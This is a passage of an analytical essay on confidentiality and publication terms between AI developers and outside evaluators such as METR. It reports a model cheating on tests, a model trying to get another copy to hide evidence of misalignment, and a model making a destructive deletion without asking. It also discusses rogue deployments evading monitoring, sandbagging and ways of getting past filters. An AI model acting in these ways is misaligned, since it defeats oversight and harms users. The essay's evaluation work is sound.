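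Critics thought the terms far too tight, objecting to the small team, the short visits and the narrow scope. One argued that nobody should call a report independent when the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite its authors back. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a post about his work for Redwood, that the agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

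The closest thing to a reply is *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists do not have to trust their judgment. She accepts that redactions make full openness impossible, but thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about redactions, but it is less convincing on scope, because good evidence about the agents' motives does not help a reader judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

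OpenAI did relax its limits on time and data. It had planned for two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice after they raised questions about the datasets and pointed out gaps in them. Much of this argument was possible only because METR had the right to describe the engagement. If the Supplier clause's secrecy about terms had applied, readers might have seen the findings without knowing which questions OpenAI had ruled out.

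### METR's agreements with Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 31 August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it was planning an independent review with METR of its own cybersecurity incidents. The two had signed an agreement by 9 September. METR also said in September that it would publish the terms of its access, but the details below come from Anthropic.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
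|---|---|---|
| Who described the terms | METR and Redwood, in their published findings | Anthropic, when it announced the agreement |
| Period under review | 26 June to 13 July 2026, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Time allowed | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits | Eight weeks, which the two sides can extend |
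| Access to staff | OpenAI staff answered questions | Employees may share confidential information |
| Payment | None, but METR used about $400,000 of free model access | Anthropic does not say |
| Control over the report | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the high-level scope and terms | Anthropic does not say |

As written, Anthropic's terms are more generous. The permission for employees matters because a developer's employees normally owe it secrecy too, and might otherwise hesitate to answer an investigator's questions. But the last row determines what the public will learn, and Anthropic's announcement does not specify it.

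METR does not appear to have published the terms yet. In late November 2026, METR's list of updates contained neither the terms nor a report on the incidents. This is weak evidence, because the list also omitted an assessment that METR published on 5 November. If the first eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they would have ended in early November, though the two sides may have extended them.

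That omitted assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describes the terms METR secured in a different engagement with the same company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR presents them as part of its general approach to transparency, so the incident agreement may well contain something similar.

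Anthropic has also become more open about whom it works with. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and disclosed early discussions with Hugging Face. Some NDAs would have kept such discussions secret.

A standing arrangement like METR's also makes the fact of an engagement less sensitive. If an evaluator is always at the company, its presence no longer suggests that a launch is near, although confirming that it is testing a particular model still would. Public lists of evaluators and participants still do not reliably show who has dropped out. The companies in METR's pilot risk assessments, for instance, could leave silently.

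## Capabilities, methods and unfavourable findings

While the model is unreleased, the public can properly learn of the biosecurity firm's 15% failure rate in two main ways. OpenAI can print it in the model's system card, deciding how to word it and what to leave out, or the firm can publish it with OpenAI's permission.

### OpenAI's publications clause

The publications clause in OpenAI's excerpts allows publication of work product only if the use is non-commercial, it does not disclose Confidential Information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing first.

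An evaluator has to meet all three conditions. A draft needs approval even if every secret has been removed, so OpenAI would have to approve even an essay that draws a general lesson from the firm's results without giving numbers or mentioning OpenAI. The first condition is awkward for a paid evaluator because a testing firm's reports also serve as its advertising, and the printed text does not define "commercial".

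The printed text also sets no grounds for refusing approval, no deadline and no duty to give reasons. Silence amounts to a refusal, because approval must be in writing. If the firm submitted its report on 21 March and OpenAI launched the model on 2 April, OpenAI could keep the report out of the launch coverage by delaying approval until 30 April. The text that OpenAI left out may limit this power.

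Under the Researcher clause, too, information in a non-commercial publication stops being secret if OpenAI approved it in writing. (The clause has a second route, for results from a released version.)

OpenAI names three reports that were published after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. Evaluators can therefore get approval, but OpenAI does not say how many drafts it has refused, delayed or altered.

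### METR's notes on its OpenAI evaluations

METR noted in its August 2025 GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, a short summary of the report, calls this openness about the NDA and the legal review unusual.

Sato said that, besides the longer extracts of reasoning, METR had removed two other things from the published version: some background to an interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication, and details of its "assurance checklist". The checklist lists assumptions that METR asks a developer to confirm, for example that nobody trained the model to hide its abilities. An evaluator with a few weeks of access cannot establish these assumptions alone. Sato said that none of the redactions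 affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR put the same note on its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, but this time included a table summarising OpenAI's assurances. Most rows contain a statement that readers can assess, such as that OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. The exception is the row on METR's forecast of the model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes in half its attempts. METR measured about 2 hours 42 minutes, projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and settled on 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. The only support listed in the table for the assumptions behind that limit is that OpenAI "shared confidential information".

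Before OpenAI told it anything, METR had chosen one of those assumptions, a 60-day allowance for models that OpenAI might already be using internally. The confidential information later made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers can follow the calculation, but they have to trust METR that the inputs were sound.

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that OpenAI will approve embarrassing findings. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating also made the model's time horizon hard to measure. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR also disclosed,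 from incidents that OpenAI had shared, that the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

In nearly identical footnotes to the November and June posts, METR described "an informal understanding" with OpenAI that reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat either evaluation as robust formal oversight.

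The understanding seems to have held, but OpenAI had little reason to break it. The November report found low risk. Despite the cheating, the June post put the model below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A harder case would arise if METR used OpenAI's confidential forecasts to conclude that the next model was likely to be dangerous. METR would then have only an informal understanding to set against OpenAI's written contract, and a court would normally start from the written terms.

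OpenAI says it checks publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is a wider review than METR describes. An accuracy check can catch a wrong date or a mislabelled checkpoint, but it can also lead to a dispute over the finding itself, such as whether 15% is the right failure rate.

A blocked report would be hard to spot from outside. The list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entry for an OpenAI model between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026. METR may have tested none, and it was busy with a larger project for part of that time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI blocked a report in those months, but the list would look the same if it had.

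### The Frontier Risk Report

The larger project was METR's pilot study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring measures.

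None of the four companies had a right to approve the report, so they could comment on an unwelcome conclusion but not block it. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits in response. METR rightly called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

Each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective and that interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without any note. The statement at the top of the report, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted, therefore covers less than it may appear to.

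Any company could also withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information. This could make an accurate report misleading. For example, if ten companies joined such an exercise and two left after discovering that their monitoring barely worked, the report would cover only the eight with tolerable monitoring, and the public would not know that two others had taken part.

METR also censored itself to some extent. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. METR lists these cuts among the effects of needing good relations with the companies, though any careful editor would have made them. It does not say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. To protect those relations, it also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite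 comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Such comparisons would be the most useful part of the report for a reader who wants to know which company's safeguards are weakest.

A commenter on the post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right, and more funding would not change it. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but donors cannot give it access to an unreleased model.

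### Anthropic's veto and what replaced it

METR has reviewed several of the published risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Three of the reviews describe publication checks that resulted from a nondisclosure agreement: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* from 2025, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* from March 2026, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* from May. A fourth, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), sets out its terms. In November, METR published its assessment of research acceleration and an accompanying review under newer terms.

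| Date | What Anthropic could do | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication, with an informal understanding that it would check only for leaks | Anthropic changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Redact, which METR could disclose, and veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trained the model |
| May 2026 | The same as in March | Anthropic redacted nothing |
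| 20 October 2026 | Redact any part, and veto the whole review | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about research acceleration |

Anthropic allowed some sharp criticism to be published while it held a veto. Its February 2026 report relied largely on a survey of 16 employees, who rated whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that the most reassuring answer available, a chance below 50%, could mean anything from 0% to 50%. Anthropic had followed up with five employees whose first answers were less reassuring, and it counted one of them as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

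METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first to readers. This was a good decision, because a developer that corrects its report can also make the criticism disappear from the review. METR's review of the summer 2025 report originally listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, but the published version listed 3 and 9, after Anthropic had addressed many of them. Such corrections are the purpose of a review, but they meant that readers saw a milder review than METR's original. In March 2026 METR dealt with this by publishing a list of the issues it had removed.

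The November terms produced by far the heaviest redactions, although they look better for the evaluator. This is probably because METR had seen more confidential information, which left the developer more to redact. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the acceleration assessment, reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers.

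METR still reached conclusions that Anthropic may have disliked. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also compared the public risk report with the private one. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less confident of this in the private version, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could make that criticism only because it had read both versions, and a company with a veto could have blocked it.

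METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published a summary on 22 September 2026. METR calls the evaluation independent and lists it as a partnership with Anthropic, but neither label shows who controlled publication. The date does not show this either, because the summary appeared before both the last review that Anthropic could veto and the first review under the newer terms.

### When an evaluator finds a dangerous capability

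OpenAI's printed terms have no exception for dangerous findings, so the biosecurity firm would need written approval even to warn that an unreleased model gives real help with a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's November terms, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the evidence for them could be redacted.

Publishing findings while withholding methods makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because the public has a strong interest in knowing that a model is dangerous and none in having the method. OpenAI's clause requires the same approval to disclose either.

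There is no documented case of a developer using an NDA to block a finding that a model was dangerous. Several findings that developers might have preferred to hide have become public, including GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the possibility of small rogue deployments. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR reported in March 2026 that this had exposed several new vulnerabilities. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI in October, with similar results.

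These cases are encouraging, but none of them involved the hardest situation, in which an evaluator wants to announce that a model is too dangerous to release while its developer is preparing to release it. In its Anthropic reviews of October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, METR criticised the reasoning but accepted the conclusion that the risk was low or very low. Its two most recent OpenAI evaluations were also broadly reassuring. Until the harder situation arises, outsiders can't know how a developer would use its approval right under real pressure, and any earlier use of that right would have left little trace.

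### When a test finds nothing

A developer has little reason to suppress a clean safety test result, and no documented case shows one doing so, although a developer might delay a result that would reveal an unannounced model. The more realistic danger is that a clean result is published without its caveats.

Caveats matter more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. A model that writes working instructions for an attack has shown that it can, but if it fails to, the evaluator has to rule out a weak test, a faulty checkpoint or deliberate underperformance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. It told readers that the sample was very limited and that the automated monitor it used for part of the search had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier dataset. METR also relied on OpenAI's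 assurance that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

An assurance like that can be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic initially indicated to METR that its training had put negligible pressure on Claude's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, so that a search of the transcripts doesn't find them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but it did publish an account of this correction.

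The episode suggests that keeping the answers confidential makes errors harder to catch, even when everyone acts in good faith. Other researchers might have spotted the doubtful answer if they could have read it, but the correction depended on METR asking the right follow-up question. Under OpenAI's clause, a developer could also approve the sentence "we found no sandbagging" and refuse the paragraph explaining why the search might have missed it. METR does not report this happening, and its published caveats run to several pages.

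### When the complaint is about access

Suppose the biosecurity firm concludes after its three weeks that it needed three months, and that OpenAI should have let it see the model's raw chain of thought. Read literally, the Supplier clause makes both complaints confidential, because the time the firm had may be a term of the agreement, and what OpenAI could have shown it is information about OpenAI's technology. The firm would therefore need permission to say publicly that its test was inadequate.

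Evaluators have published a good deal about inadequate access. METR's November 2025 report includes a dated log of what OpenAI provided. On 12 November, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR had about two days to do so before it sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November. In June 2026, METR criticised the format itself, writing that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade their developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

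Reviewers of Anthropic made similar admissions. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked in 2025 to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

There is no documented case of a developer stopping an evaluator from complaining about access. But nearly all the known complaints come from METR, which takes no payment for this work and has a reputation for publishing the limitations of its work. A small firm that depends on fees has more to lose by saying publicly that a client gave it too little time. If such firms rarely complain, they may be satisfied, they may have asked for permission and not received it, or they may never have asked.

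### The developers' case for review

Developers have a good argument for reviewing drafts before publication. OpenAI says it wants to enable publications that advance understanding of safety without compromising confidential information or intellectual property. The November 2025 bug supports its claim about accuracy. OpenAI knew something about the checkpoint that METR did not, and a report published two days earlier could have contained misleading numbers through no fault of METR's.

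Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its November redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa, citing an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

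This is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare for powerful AI. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument and the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

METR accepts much of the case for developer review. Its notes on the OpenAI evaluations call it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. Accepting review also helps evaluators get access, because a developer that could not check a draft would probably show them less.

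But none of this justifies a veto. A developer can protect secrets with a right to redact and address mistakes with a right to comment, and if it disagrees with the findings it can publish its own reply. A veto would also let it block criticism that contains neither a secret nor a mistake. METR said in March and May 2026 that it wanted to limit Anthropic's review to redactions, and by November it described a right to redact and no veto. Anthropic's willingness to work that way is good evidence that a developer can share sensitive material without having a veto.

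A redaction right can still come close to a veto if it covers "any non-public information", because an evaluator's unpublished conclusions are non-public. An evaluator therefore also needs written rights to state its main conclusions and to tell readers when redactions affect those conclusions. METR appears to have had both rights in November, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

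Cotra argues for publishing the evidence because she thinks nobody can build safety standards on judgments that outsiders cannot examine. In an established field, an auditor can report a pass or a fail because other experts know what the test involves. But the study of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods yet, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

In the November assessment, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that it said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Outside researchers cannot redo METR's full analysis to check the estimate, because Anthropic has redacted much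 of the evidence behind it.

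## When the obligations end

If OpenAI refuses to approve the biosecurity firm's report, the firm may be able to publish it later. Some of the duties in OpenAI's excerpts lapse after a set time, and others when the model goes on sale. The wait depends on which clauses the firm signed and what it wants to publish.

### The timetable in each clause

Under the publications clause, a model's outputs remain Confidential Information if OpenAI has not released the model by the proposed publication date. Suppose the firm has tested a model that OpenAI plans to launch on 2 April. The outputs would still be confidential if the firm proposed to publish on 1 April, but no longer confidential under this clause if it proposed 3 April. The firm doesn't control the launch, though, and if OpenAI postponed it to May, the outputs would still be confidential on 3 April.

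Releasing the model removes only one of the reasons for secrecy. If the firm also signed the Supplier clause, the 15% failure rate it found is still confidential as work product, and the publications clause still requires OpenAI's written approval for any publication. The release gives the firm a better argument for approval, though, because OpenAI can no longer object that the report would reveal an unannounced model.

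The excerpt of the Supplier clause requires the evaluator to hold Confidential Information "in strict confidence" and sets no end to that obligation. The text OpenAI left out may contain a time limit, because contracts often deal with duration in a separate section.

A court might not enforce a confidentiality duty indefinitely, even if the agreement sets no time limit. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Sharing Trade Secrets with Other Organizations* (2025), a draft guide from a legal research institute, warns that some courts are sceptical of duties with no time limit because they can restrict competition. It cites a 2016 ruling in which a federal court in Illinois invalidated a nondisclosure clause partly for that reason. It also cites an Illinois statute under which the lack of a time limit alone does not make such a duty void.

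Only the Researcher clause sets a limit in years. It ends the duty of confidentiality for "any information after 2 years following the disclosure thereof", except for trade secrets. The two years run separately for each disclosure. The duty covering what OpenAI told the firm on 1 March 2026 ends at the start of March 2028, and the duty covering what it said on 21 March ends almost three weeks later. An evaluator that works with OpenAI continuously will have some duties expiring as others begin, so it needs a dated record of everything it receives.

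It is less clear when the two years begin for the firm's own results, such as its 15% failure rate, because OpenAI never disclosed them to the firm. The period might start when OpenAI gave the firm access or when the model produced the answers. On the reading least favorable to the firm, it never starts. OpenAI did not publish this clause's definition of Proprietary Information, so the clause may not cover the failure rate. An evaluator could avoid the uncertainty about timing by asking for a fixed start date, such as the last day of testing.

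### Why trade secrets have no time limit

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Researcher clause protects such information "for as long as it is a trade secret", which could be decades.

OpenAI's lawyers had a good reason to exempt trade secrets from the two-year limit. Companies often cite their NDAs as evidence that they took reasonable measures to protect a secret, and an NDA that expires can undermine that claim. Garrett, Murnane and Krachie (2026) warn in *The Risk of Expiring NDAs to Trade Secret Status Under the DTSA* that letting an NDA expire may inadvertently destroy trade-secret status under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute.

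That loss would also affect OpenAI's claims against third parties. Suppose OpenAI explained its biological filter to the firm in March 2026 under an NDA whose secrecy obligations all ended after two years. If a rival stole the design in 2029, it could argue in court that the design was no longer a trade secret, because OpenAI had left two virologists free to publish it.

Courts have differed on how much an expired NDA matters. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) cites rulings from 1997 and 2008 that an owner whose NDA had expired was no longer taking reasonable measures to protect its secrets. In a later case, the solar company Alta Devices accused LG Electronics of misusing technology it had disclosed under an NDA. LG replied that its duty of confidence had ended. According to Skadden's *Trade Secrets* (2019), Alta narrowly avoided dismissal, but the NDA's time limit was likely to remain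 an obstacle.

A careless time limit in an NDA can be expensive. BladeRoom, a data-centre builder, shared confidential information with its rival Emerson while they discussed a sale. BladeRoom had drafted their NDA in 2011, and it provided that "this agreement shall terminate on the date 2 years from the date hereof". Facebook later chose Emerson's design for a data centre in Sweden, and BladeRoom sued. A jury awarded BladeRoom $30 million for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, and the judge added $30 million in punitive damages.

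In *BladeRoom Group Ltd. v. Emerson Electric* (2021), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the judgment because all of Emerson's duties under the NDA had ended in August 2013, and it was unclear whether the jury thought the misuse came before or after that date. The court rejected the trade-secret finding along with the contract finding, because BladeRoom's trade-secret claim depended on the duties written in the NDA. It kept this result when it amended its opinion in December 2021 (Justia, *BladeRoom Group Ltd. v. Emerson Electric Co*, 2021).

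The Researcher clause avoids BladeRoom's mistake because its two-year limit runs from each disclosure and does not apply to trade secrets. Skadden recommends considering the same trade-secret exemption whenever an owner has to accept a time limit. Because the exemption is ordinary drafting, it is not evidence that OpenAI wanted to silence its testers indefinitely.

The exemption will be hard to apply in 2028 if the evaluator does not know which parts of what it learned are trade secrets. The printed text does not require OpenAI to label them. The Sedona Conference notes that NDAs typically require the owner to mark the trade secrets it shares, so an evaluator could reasonably ask OpenAI to do the same.

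If a dispute reached court, OpenAI might have to prove that the information was a trade secret. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) reversed a $40 million verdict for Comet. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant, XP, had to prove that outsiders could readily discover the secrets by proper means. Under the federal statute, Comet had to prove that they could not. California's rule differs (Holland & Knight, 2026), and a claim for breach of an NDA might follow neither rule. If the federal rule applied, it would help an evaluator that wants to publish a score from a released model, because anyone with an account can measure the same thing. It would help much less with the design of a filter, which outsiders can't see.

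Many secrets also lose their value within two years. The Sedona Conference gives the examples of a marketing strategy, which becomes public once a company carries it out, and pricing data, which goes stale. A launch date is like the marketing strategy, and a test score is like the pricing data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the new models with GPT-5 and four generations in between, although GPT-5.6 came only eleven months after GPT-5. By 2028 a rival would gain little from knowing how a 2026 model scored. Training methods and filter designs may keep their value longer, because a developer can reuse them in later models.

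However, commercial value is a poor guide to danger. Suppose that in March 2026 the firm found a way to reword requests that still gets them past OpenAI's filters two years later. If the method has no commercial value, the two-year limit would free the firm to publish it, even though publication could help an attacker. A harmless but commercially valuable detail of how OpenAI trained the filters could stay secret for decades. An evaluator needs its own policy on hazardous findings, because the contractual duty to keep them secret may end while they are still dangerous.

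### What a release frees

The Researcher clause also lets an evaluator publish information sooner, without OpenAI's approval, if it results from the version of OpenAI's technology that the company has made generally available to the public. This exception applies only to a "noncommercial research or academic publication", so it would not cover a sales brochure or a phone call with a reporter.

An announcement does not make a model generally available. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the model and its price on 26 June 2026, but the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. General release came on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). In the thirteen days between, the model was public knowledge and some businesses were already using it, but an evaluator could not have relied on the exception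 for generally available models.

The exception depends on which version the evaluator tested, not when. An evaluator can publish a June score in July if OpenAI has by then released the version tested. OpenAI added a parenthesis to clarify that results from any other version do not qualify. According to the system card, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. At most one of the three can be the version released to the public.

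Even if one checkpoint was identical to the released model, SecureBio had it with the biological filters switched off, which the public never did. Whether SecureBio's score counts as a result from the released version depends on whether "OpenAI Technology" means the model alone or the model with its filters, and OpenAI did not publish the definition.

The same difficulty arises with hidden reasoning. An evaluator with access to the raw chain of thought, as METR had, could argue that the reasoning came from the released model and can therefore be disclosed. OpenAI could answer that the exception doesn't apply because the released version doesn't show raw reasoning to the public. The printed wording doesn't settle the question, so a cautious evaluator would ask before quoting any of the reasoning.

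The case is clearer for information OpenAI gives an evaluator about itself. A description of its training methods, or an account of something that went wrong inside the company, does not result from the released version, so it stays confidential after the launch.

OpenAI can lift confidentiality from more information by publishing results than by releasing the model. Its system card includes SecureBio's score of 85% for the railfree version on ReproBAIT, which tests whether an AI agent can rebuild biological AI models from scientific papers. That score is now public, although OpenAI never released the railfree version. The card also gives SecureBio's best score on the Virology Capabilities Test, 53.5%, without specifying which version earned it. If SecureBio had published nothing of its own, its scores for the weaker versions could still be secret.

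### Running the test again

An evaluator that cannot publish its results can wait until the model launches and repeat the test on the public version. The Future of Life Institute's account of OpenAI's practice suggests that the evaluator could then publish without approval. The biosecurity firm would pay about $120 for 400 answers of 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) each, at OpenAI's price of $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol.

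The new test would show how the product on sale behaves, which is what most of its users need to know. It would also give the firm transcripts to share with other researchers, who could repeat the test. If the released model gives useful answers to 8 of the 400 requests, the firm can publish a failure rate of 2%. But it can't reveal that the rate was 15% in March, so readers won't learn that OpenAI fixed a serious weakness, or that it may have done so because of the firm's warning.

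The new test also wouldn't show what the model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. A low score on the public version could therefore mean that the model isn't very capable or that the safeguards work well. The difference matters because someone who gets around the safeguards can use whatever capabilities the model has. OpenAI invites security professionals to apply for models with fewer safeguards, but they would again need OpenAI's permission.

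Safeguards can also interrupt the test. OpenAI's systems may pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and flagged activity can trigger a review of the whole account. A firm that sends 400 disguised requests for help with viruses looks much like an attacker, so it might lose its account before finishing the test.

The firm must also avoid using what it learned in March. If it reran only the 60 requests that had worked on the unreleased model, it would be using Confidential Information for its own purposes, which the Supplier clause forbids. Running all 400 requests from its dated copy avoids most of this problem, especially if the person who runs them has not seen the earlier results.

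Even a careful repeat of a test may not match the original result. OpenAI's best score for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of virology questions from SecureBio was 55.5%, two points above SecureBio's best on its virology test. The questions or settings may have differed. OpenAI also keeps changing models after launch, so an evaluator who tests in August may not be testing the version released in July. OpenAI warns in the system card that scores from recent snapshots of older models may differ slightly from those it published.

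### GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and June 2028

The dates of the GPT-5.6 Sol launch can illustrate how the clauses in OpenAI's printed text work together. This example does not describe METR's actual contract, which is not public, although METR has said that it may freely publish anything that depends only on information that is now public.

Suppose OpenAI gives an evaluator its material on 1 June 2026 and the evaluator finishes testing the same day. The evaluator now holds a score from the final version, a score from the version without safeguards, an extract of raw reasoning, and OpenAI's account of an internal incident. The general release is on 9 July 2026, and the two-year limit ends on 1 June 2028. The table shows the evaluator's obligations in mid-August 2026 and mid-June 2028.

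| Material | Researcher clause, August 2026 | Researcher clause, June 2028 | Supplier and publications clauses, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the final version | Free for noncommercial publication, if OpenAI released that same version | Free for any use, unless it is a trade secret, which is unlikely | Needs approval as work product, although the model is now public |
| Score from the version without safeguards | Confidential, unless OpenAI has published it | Probably free | Needs approval; this version is still non-public |
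| Extract of raw reasoning | Probably confidential | Uncertain; OpenAI may claim it as a trade secret | Needs approval |
| Account of an internal incident | Confidential, apart from anything OpenAI has published | Free, except for any trade secrets in it | Needs approval, apart from anything OpenAI has published |

The last column assumes that the unprinted parts of the contract contain no time limit. If they contain one, the evaluator's position in June 2028 could be much better.

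The incident account would be partly public by August. The system card summarises three incidents from OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. If the evaluator's account concerned the same incident, the evaluator could repeat that summary but not, for example, explain how OpenAI's monitor had detected the problem. It could publish the rest in June 2028 unless those details were still a trade secret. Trade secret law protects information with economic value, so an incident does not qualify merely because it embarrasses the company.

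The reasoning extract is harder to judge. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited METR to thirty quotations in the Hugging Face report, so it would probably make a similar claim here. A rival could learn a lot from thousands of pages of raw reasoning, and might train its own model on them, but it would learn far less from two or three sentences in which a model plans to cheat on a test. An evaluator would therefore have a much stronger case for publishing a short extract than a full transcript.

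### Models that OpenAI never releases

A developer may abandon a model because it costs too much to run, because a better one is ready, or because tests show that it is too dangerous to sell. The release trigger then never takes effect. The model stays non-public under the publications clause, so the evaluator always needs OpenAI's permission to publish its results. This is especially unfortunate when OpenAI stopped because of the evaluator's own findings, since other developers might be about to build something similar.

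The Researcher clause is better for the evaluator in this situation, because its two-year limit does not depend on a release. If the biosecurity firm had signed it and OpenAI had abandoned the model, the firm could start describing its findings in late March 2028, except for trade secrets. OpenAI might argue that results from a failed model are still trade secrets, since a rival could save money by learning which approach did not work. That argument is reasonable for details of how OpenAI trained the model, but weak for the bare finding that the model could help someone make a dangerous virus.

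Some models are used only by the developer's own researchers or selected customers and never become generally available. OpenAI objected to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 becoming a long-term default, but a model that stayed in limited preview would remain non-public under the printed terms, even if hundreds of companies relied on it. An outside evaluator also could not rerun its test unless OpenAI gave it access again.

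An evaluator's original records may be the only evidence it ever has about an unreleased model. The Sedona Conference notes that NDAs can require the recipient to return or destroy what it received when the work ends. OpenAI published no such clause, but its contracts may contain one. If the evaluator had to delete its transcripts in 2026, it might be free to speak in 2028 but have nothing to support what it said. It could ask for an exception that lets its outside lawyers keep one copy until the confidentiality period ends. The Sedona Conference describes a similar exception for documents that relate to a dispute.

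## Whether the developer owes secrecy in return

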